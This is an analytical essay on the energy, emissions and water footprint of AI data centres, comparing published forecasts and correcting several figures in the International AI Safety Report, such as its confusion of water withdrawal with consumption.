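The IEA forecasts that world electricity use will grow from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, less than 3% of the world total, and account for about 9% of the growth. Factories, electric vehicles and air conditioning together would add far more to demand.

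But data centres are clustered, while electric vehicles and air conditioners are spread over whole countries. In the Berkeley projection, data centres account for a third of US growth in electricity use between 2024 and 2030. American utilities had little recent experience of meeting growth in demand. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) notes that demand rose by 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, then by 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025.

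Data centres are most concentrated in Virginia, where they already use more than a quarter of the state's electricity. EPRI projects that this share will reach 41–59% by 2030, while a brief on the same study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, *Powering Intelligence*, gives 39–57%. In EPRI's middle scenario, data centres' share of electricity passes 20% in seven more states: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming.

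A single site can be a problem for a local grid. A campus that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.8 TWh, or 0.03% of the world's electricity in 2030, but it needs as much power as about 800,000 homes and takes it at one or a few points on the grid. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that such a site can be ready in 12–24 months, whereas new power plants and transmission lines usually take three to seven years. Forecasting errors are also more serious locally. If a project moves from one state to another, the total for the continent stays the same, but one utility faces a shortage and the other has an unused power line.

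The costs have already appeared in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, including northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs of the December 2025 auction to data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028. PJM's demand forecast for 2028–29 then rose by about 2 GW, largely because of data centres, but the July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply for that period. Households pay part of the auction costs through their bills.

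In 2025 the Texas grid operator forecast that data centres and cryptocurrency miners would add 33 GW of demand by 2031, more than a third of the grid's record demand. Crosier and colleagues cite an estimate that planned data centres in the state total roughly 100 GW, which exceeds that record.

Many of those projects will never be built, which limits the strain but makes it harder to plan for. If US demand grows faster than expected, there is little time to add power plants before 2030. Carter and colleagues modelled a case where data centres use 14% of US generation in 2030 instead of 10%, and found that existing gas and coal plants would supply 55–85% of the extra electricity.

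## Emissions and water: the report's figures and later estimates

Bengio's group estimated that AI causes 0.1–0.28% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. They multiplied the 1% of these emissions that comes from data centres and the networks that carry data by the 10–28% of data-centre energy that goes to AI. The second figure doesn't cover networks, which use about as much electricity as data centres. The calculation therefore roughly doubles the estimate of AI's emissions unless AI also uses 10–28% of the networks' energy, and the group gave no evidence that it does.

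A few months later, the IEA's *Energy and AI* put data centres alone at about 0.5% of CO2 emissions. Applying the same AI shares to that figure gives 0.05–0.14% for AI, half the published estimate.

AI's share has grown since then. The UN University study by Aczel and colleagues attributed a fifth of data centres' electricity use in 2025 to AI, according to Zawya's *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*. The IEA's figures for AI-focused data centres imply about 32%, although these sites can also run other work and some AI runs elsewhere.

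Alex de Vries-Gao, who had earlier estimated the electricity use of Nvidia's AI chips, used companies' sustainability reports, emissions data and water benchmarks to estimate AI's footprint in 2025. He put its emissions at 32.6–79.7 million tonnes of CO2, according to Madhyamam's *AI's water use now exceeds global bottled water consumption*. Aczel and colleagues estimated 189 million tonnes for all data centres that year. If those 189 million tonnes are 0.5% of the world total, de Vries-Gao's range for AI is 0.09–0.21%.

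| Basis | AI's share of energy-related emissions |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, with networks | 0.1–0.28% |
| Data centres only, AI using 10–28% of their energy | 0.05–0.14% |
| Data centres only, AI using 20–32%, as in 2025 | 0.10–0.16% |
| De Vries-Gao, 2025 | 0.09–0.21% |

The published range still fits the newer estimates, but partly by luck, because growth in AI's share has offset some of the error.

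None of these figures includes embodied emissions, which come from making and disposing of hardware. The International AI Safety Report cites research in which these account for up to half of a model's total emissions, depending on where the model runs. If the share were half across all AI, total emissions would be twice the operational figure. Chip plants are large emitters. Intel's Ocotillo campus in Arizona, for example, directly emitted over 200,000 tonnes in 2023, not counting emissions from the electricity it used.

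### How clean the electricity will be

The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, still only about 2% of the world's electricity-sector emissions. Aczel and colleagues expect 399 million tonnes as early as 2030, according to Zawya. The forecasts differ mainly in emissions per kilowatt-hour, since they expect nearly the same electricity use in 2030 (950 TWh for the IEA and 945 TWh for Aczel and colleagues). Aczel and colleagues' totals work out to 422 grams per kWh in both 2025 and 2030, so they apparently assume that the grid gets no cleaner. The IEA's figure works out to about 360 grams now, and would fall to about 290 grams in 2035 if data centres use about 1,200 TWh that year, as in its 2025 Base Case.

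These totals are hard to reconcile with the 548 grams per kWh that the International AI Safety Report gives for US data centres. Either that figure is too high or the IEA's world total is too low. At 548 grams per kWh, 200 TWh of use in the United States would cause 110 million tonnes of emissions. That would leave only about 65 million tonnes of the IEA's current total for the other 285 TWh, or 230 grams per kWh, which is low for a group of countries that includes China, where coal supplies most of the electricity.

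Even on the IEA's numbers, emissions are moving away from the climate target in the 2025 report. Data centres and networks together would have to halve their emissions by 2030 to stay on the IEA's path to net zero by 2050. They emitted 330 million tonnes in 2020. If that year is the baseline, the target is about 165 million tonnes, which data centres alone now exceed.

### Company accounts and offsets

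A company can count the emissions from its electricity in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies each site. Market-based accounting credits the company for clean electricity it has bought by contract, even if that electricity is generated elsewhere or at another time of day. For example, a company that uses 1 TWh from a grid with a carbon intensity of 370 grams per kWh has location-based emissions of 370,000 tonnes. If it buys clean electricity equal to 80% of its use, its market-based emissions fall to 74,000 tonnes, although its data centres still draw the same amount from the same grid.

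Meta estimates that training its Llama 3 models caused 11,380 tonnes of emissions. The company then bought as much renewable energy as the training had used, which can bring the total to zero under market-based accounting.

Market-based figures can also rise faster than electricity use. Google reported that its data centres used 17% more energy in 2023 than in 2022, while its emissions from energy rose 37%. This kind of gap can occur when clean electricity purchases grow more slowly than electricity use. For example, a company that uses 100 units of electricity and covers 60 with clean purchases reports emissions on 40. If its use rises to 117 and its purchases only to 62, it reports emissions on 55, an increase of 37.5%.

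Google's total emissions were 14.3 million tonnes in 2023, up 13% in a year and 48% since 2019. The company attributed the rise to data-centre energy and linked it to the use of AI in its products. The total covers all of Google's business, so the 48% rise shows the company's difficulty in meeting its climate goals but doesn't measure AI's emissions.

The International AI Safety Report says that carbon offsets may not always reduce emissions. A buyer has to show that the reduction would not have happened without the money, a requirement called additionality. If a developer would have built a wind farm anyway, selling certificates from it lowers the buyer's reported emissions without reducing actual emissions. The concern is sound, but the report's only source for it is a 2012 assessment of the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that credited projects in developing countries. The report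 also discusses renewable power contracts and offset certificates together, although a long-term contract that finances a new solar farm can add clean electricity, unlike a certificate from an old one.

### Nuclear deals and on-site gas

The same test applies to the nuclear deals that Bengio's group listed. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy all the output of a closed plant at Three Mile Island for 20 years once it reopens, which adds supply. Amazon's deal was for up to 960 MW from a plant that was already running, so other customers would have to get that power elsewhere. US regulators then refused a change that would have let more power flow to Amazon's site. Google ordered small modular reactors, which don't exist yet at commercial scale in the United States. The group expected them to help fill the gap "in the short to medium term", but cited a study in which they produce 2 to 30 times as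 much waste per unit of energy as large reactors.

Since then, some US data-centre developers have turned to gas, planning to generate their own electricity on site because grid connections are slow. The IEA tracked these projects with satellite images and found that about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas turbines are also in short supply, however, and most developers would still prefer to connect to the grid.

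The IEA found that a reliable on-site supply needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. If the 15–27 GW figure refers to capacity, it could serve 9–21 GW of demand. By a rough calculation, gas plants meeting that demand all year, at an assumed 450 grams per kWh, would emit 35–80 million tonnes. Much of that would replace emissions from grid electricity, so compared with a US grid at 370 grams per kWh, they would add about 6–15 million tonnes a year. The gap would widen if the grid became cleaner while the companies kept running their turbines.

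### The "trillions of litres"

The 2025 International AI Safety Report states that some researchers expect AI's water consumption to reach "trillions of litres by 2027". One of its two sources for this, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), projected water withdrawal of 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres (4.2–6.6 trillion litres) for that year. It projected consumption of 0.38–0.60 billion cubic metres (380–600 billion litres), about a tenth as much. The current version of the paper is newer than the safety report, but *How much water does AI consume?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, also labels the larger figure as withdrawal.

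Withdrawal far exceeds consumption because many power stations take in river water for cooling and return nearly all of it, somewhat warmer. Li and colleagues give US averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn per kWh and 3.1 litres consumed. Multiplying 85–134 TWh of computing by a PUE of 1.1 and by 43.8 litres gives 4.1–6.5 trillion litres, almost all of the projected withdrawal. Using 3.1 litres instead, and adding 1 litre per kWh for cooling at the data centre, gives consumption of about 375–590 billion litres. Both results are very close to the published ranges, so the researchers probably applied US averages to the whole world.

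Other writers have blurred the distinction between withdrawal and consumption. The World Bank's Water Blog calls the larger figure "water demand". *Expert Assessment* correctly calls it withdrawal but compares it with Denmark's yearly consumption, whereas Li and colleagues had compared it with Denmark's withdrawal.

The projection also has a problem in the opposite direction, because the 85–134 TWh is de Vries-Gao's older estimate, which covers only the chips made in 2027. If the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grows steadily towards the IEA's projection for 2030, it will reach about 240 TWh in 2027. At Li and colleagues' rate of about 4.5 litres per kWh, the data centres would consume about 1.1 trillion litres of water. "Trillions" would require a rate about twice as high, and published rates vary by more than a factor of two.

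| Consumption by all data centres | Earlier figure | 2030 | Litres per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy, cooling water only | 222 billion litres (2025) | 644 billion litres | 0.5 (2025) |
| IEA | 560 billion litres (2025 report) | 1,200 billion litres | 1.3 |
| Aczel and colleagues | 4,500 billion litres (2025) | 9,300 billion litres | 10 |

The first row comes from Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*, and its last column uses the IEA's electricity total. The third row comes from Zawya. AI-focused sites would consume about 310 billion litres in 2027 at the IEA's rate and 2.4 trillion litres at Aczel and colleagues' rate.

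De Vries-Gao's range for AI's water use in 2025, 312.5–764.6 billion litres, is also high compared with the IEA's figures. The top of his range exceeds the IEA's 560 billion litres for all data centres, including AI. Different estimates of AI's share of electricity can't explain this, so he must have assumed much more water per kilowatt-hour.

Companies' metered figures are firmer, but they cover only water used at the data centre. Google's own sites withdrew 29 billion litres in 2023 and consumed more than 23 billion, according to Li and colleagues, and nearly 80% was drinking water. Google's water consumption rose by about 20% in 2022 and 17% in 2023, while Microsoft's rose by about 34% and 22%. *Expert Assessment* cites Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant. That figure also excludes water used by power stations, which can account for 80%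 or more of data centres' water use, according to the World Bank.

The older estimate that a chatbot uses half a litre of water for every 10–50 answers includes the water used by power stations. Li and colleagues calculated it for GPT-3, a 2020 model, and assumed 4 watt-hours per answer. A simple query today uses 0.34 watt-hours. If the water used per kilowatt-hour is unchanged, half a litre would cover about 350 answers at the US average instead of 30.

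In 2023 Intel's Ocotillo plant withdrew 10,561 million litres of water. The International AI Safety Report mistakenly equates this with the use of over 200,000 households at 144 litres a day each, but its source, the European Environment Agency, gives 144 litres per person. The plant therefore withdrew about as much as 200,000 Europeans receive at home. That equals the indoor use of about 55,000 American homes, at 522 litres a day each.

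### A 24-fold spread

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, reviewed 31 studies of data centres' water use, 90% of them published since 2023. To show how much researchers' choices can change a result, he estimated US data centres' water consumption in 2030 with the lowest values he had selected from the literature, then with the highest. The high estimate was about 24 times the low one.

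He used four inputs: the electricity that computing equipment uses, the water that cooling consumes per kWh, PUE, and the water that power stations consume per kWh. Putting his values into the formula gives a range of about 405 billion to 9,670 billion litres.

| Change to the high case | Low value | High value | Resulting consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9,670 billion litres |
| Less water for cooling | 0.22 litres per kWh | 2.5 litres per kWh | 8,270 billion litres |
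| Lower PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | 6,370 billion litres |
| Less computing | 295 TWh | 612 TWh | 4,660 billion litres |
| Less water at power stations | 1.11 litres per kWh | 7.6 litres per kWh | 2,720 billion litres |

The figure used for water at power stations has by far the largest effect, and neither extreme is a good guess. The 7.6 litres comes from 1995–2000 power-station data, cited through two earlier studies, and the 1.11 litres leaves out hydropower. Three other figures that Li and colleagues cite fall between 3.1 and 4.35 litres. The 24-fold spread is also a range of possible results rather than a gap between two actual forecasts. Part of it reflects real uncertainty about how much computing there will be.

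The trickiest choice is how much of a reservoir's evaporation to attribute to hydropower. A gross figure counts all of it, while a net figure subtracts what would have evaporated from the land and river without the dam. Many reservoirs also serve irrigation, flood control or recreation, so researchers can assign all the evaporation to electricity or only a share. In a US example that Masanet gives, the result is 84 litres per kWh if gross evaporation is assigned entirely to electricity, but 4.32 litres if net evaporation is shared equally among the reservoirs' uses. Of the studies that estimated water use at power stations, 85% didn't explain how they had handled this, or even mention hydropower.

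Evaporation from hydropower reservoirs probably explains much of Aczel and colleagues' high total. Published consumption figures for other kinds of power station are below 5 litres per kWh, and cooling at the data centre rarely adds more than a few litres, so an average of 10 litres is hard to reach without counting a lot of reservoir evaporation.

Masanet also found that more than three-quarters of the studies used cooling or PUE values that didn't clearly fit the places, years or equipment they covered. Only one study estimated peak demand, although evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days, when a town's water system may be under the most strain. National totals are little help in deciding whether a particular town can supply a data centre.

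### Cooling with less water

In a cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air and part of it evaporates, which removes heat using little electricity. A dry cooler blows outside air over sealed pipes, so no water evaporates. But conventional equipment needs cool air or liquid, so on warm days the operator also has to run chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Chillers use a lot of electricity, which increases the water consumed at power stations.

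Suppose a site with cooling towers has a PUE of 1.15 and evaporates 1 litre for each kWh of computing, while a site with dry coolers evaporates nothing but has a PUE of 1.30. If power stations consume 3.1 litres per kWh of electricity, the first site uses 4.6 litres in total per kWh of computing and the second uses 4.0. Dry cooling then saves 12% of the water but uses 13% more electricity. If power stations consume 7.6 litres per kWh, dry cooling no longer saves water overall, but it still moves the water use from the data centre's town to wherever the power station is, which can be worthwhile if the town is short of water.

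AI equipment may weaken this trade-off. Its racks are so dense that operators often cool the chips with liquid, and newer designs can use liquid at 45 °C or more. Masanet uses the rule of thumb that a dry cooler can bring liquid to within 5 °C of the outside air temperature, so it can supply 45 °C liquid without a chiller until the air reaches 40 °C. Most places are cooler than that nearly all the time. If PUE fell to 1.1 with no evaporation on site, the total in the example would be 3.4 litres, a quarter less than with cooling towers, and the site would use less electricity.

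Companies often describe such systems as "closed-loop", but the term doesn't guarantee low water use, because some closed-loop systems still spray water on the outside of the pipes. For a truly dry system at a 100 MW data centre, Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water loop takes only 0.5–1.5 million litres, as much as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. Older sites will keep their cooling towers for years. Even in Rystad's most aggressive water-saving scenario, cooling water use reaches 388 billion litres in 2030, 75% more than in 2025, according to Down To Earth.

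As less water evaporates on site, the source of electricity determines most of the remaining water use. Li and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 would have consumed 2.4 million litres of water in Texas and 15.3 million in Washington State, including 14.1 million to generate the electricity. Washington gets most of its power from dams, which emit little carbon, so a company that chose Washington over Texas could cut its emissions but raise its water footprint. The size of the estimated increase would depend largely on how the researchers counted evaporation from the reservoirs.
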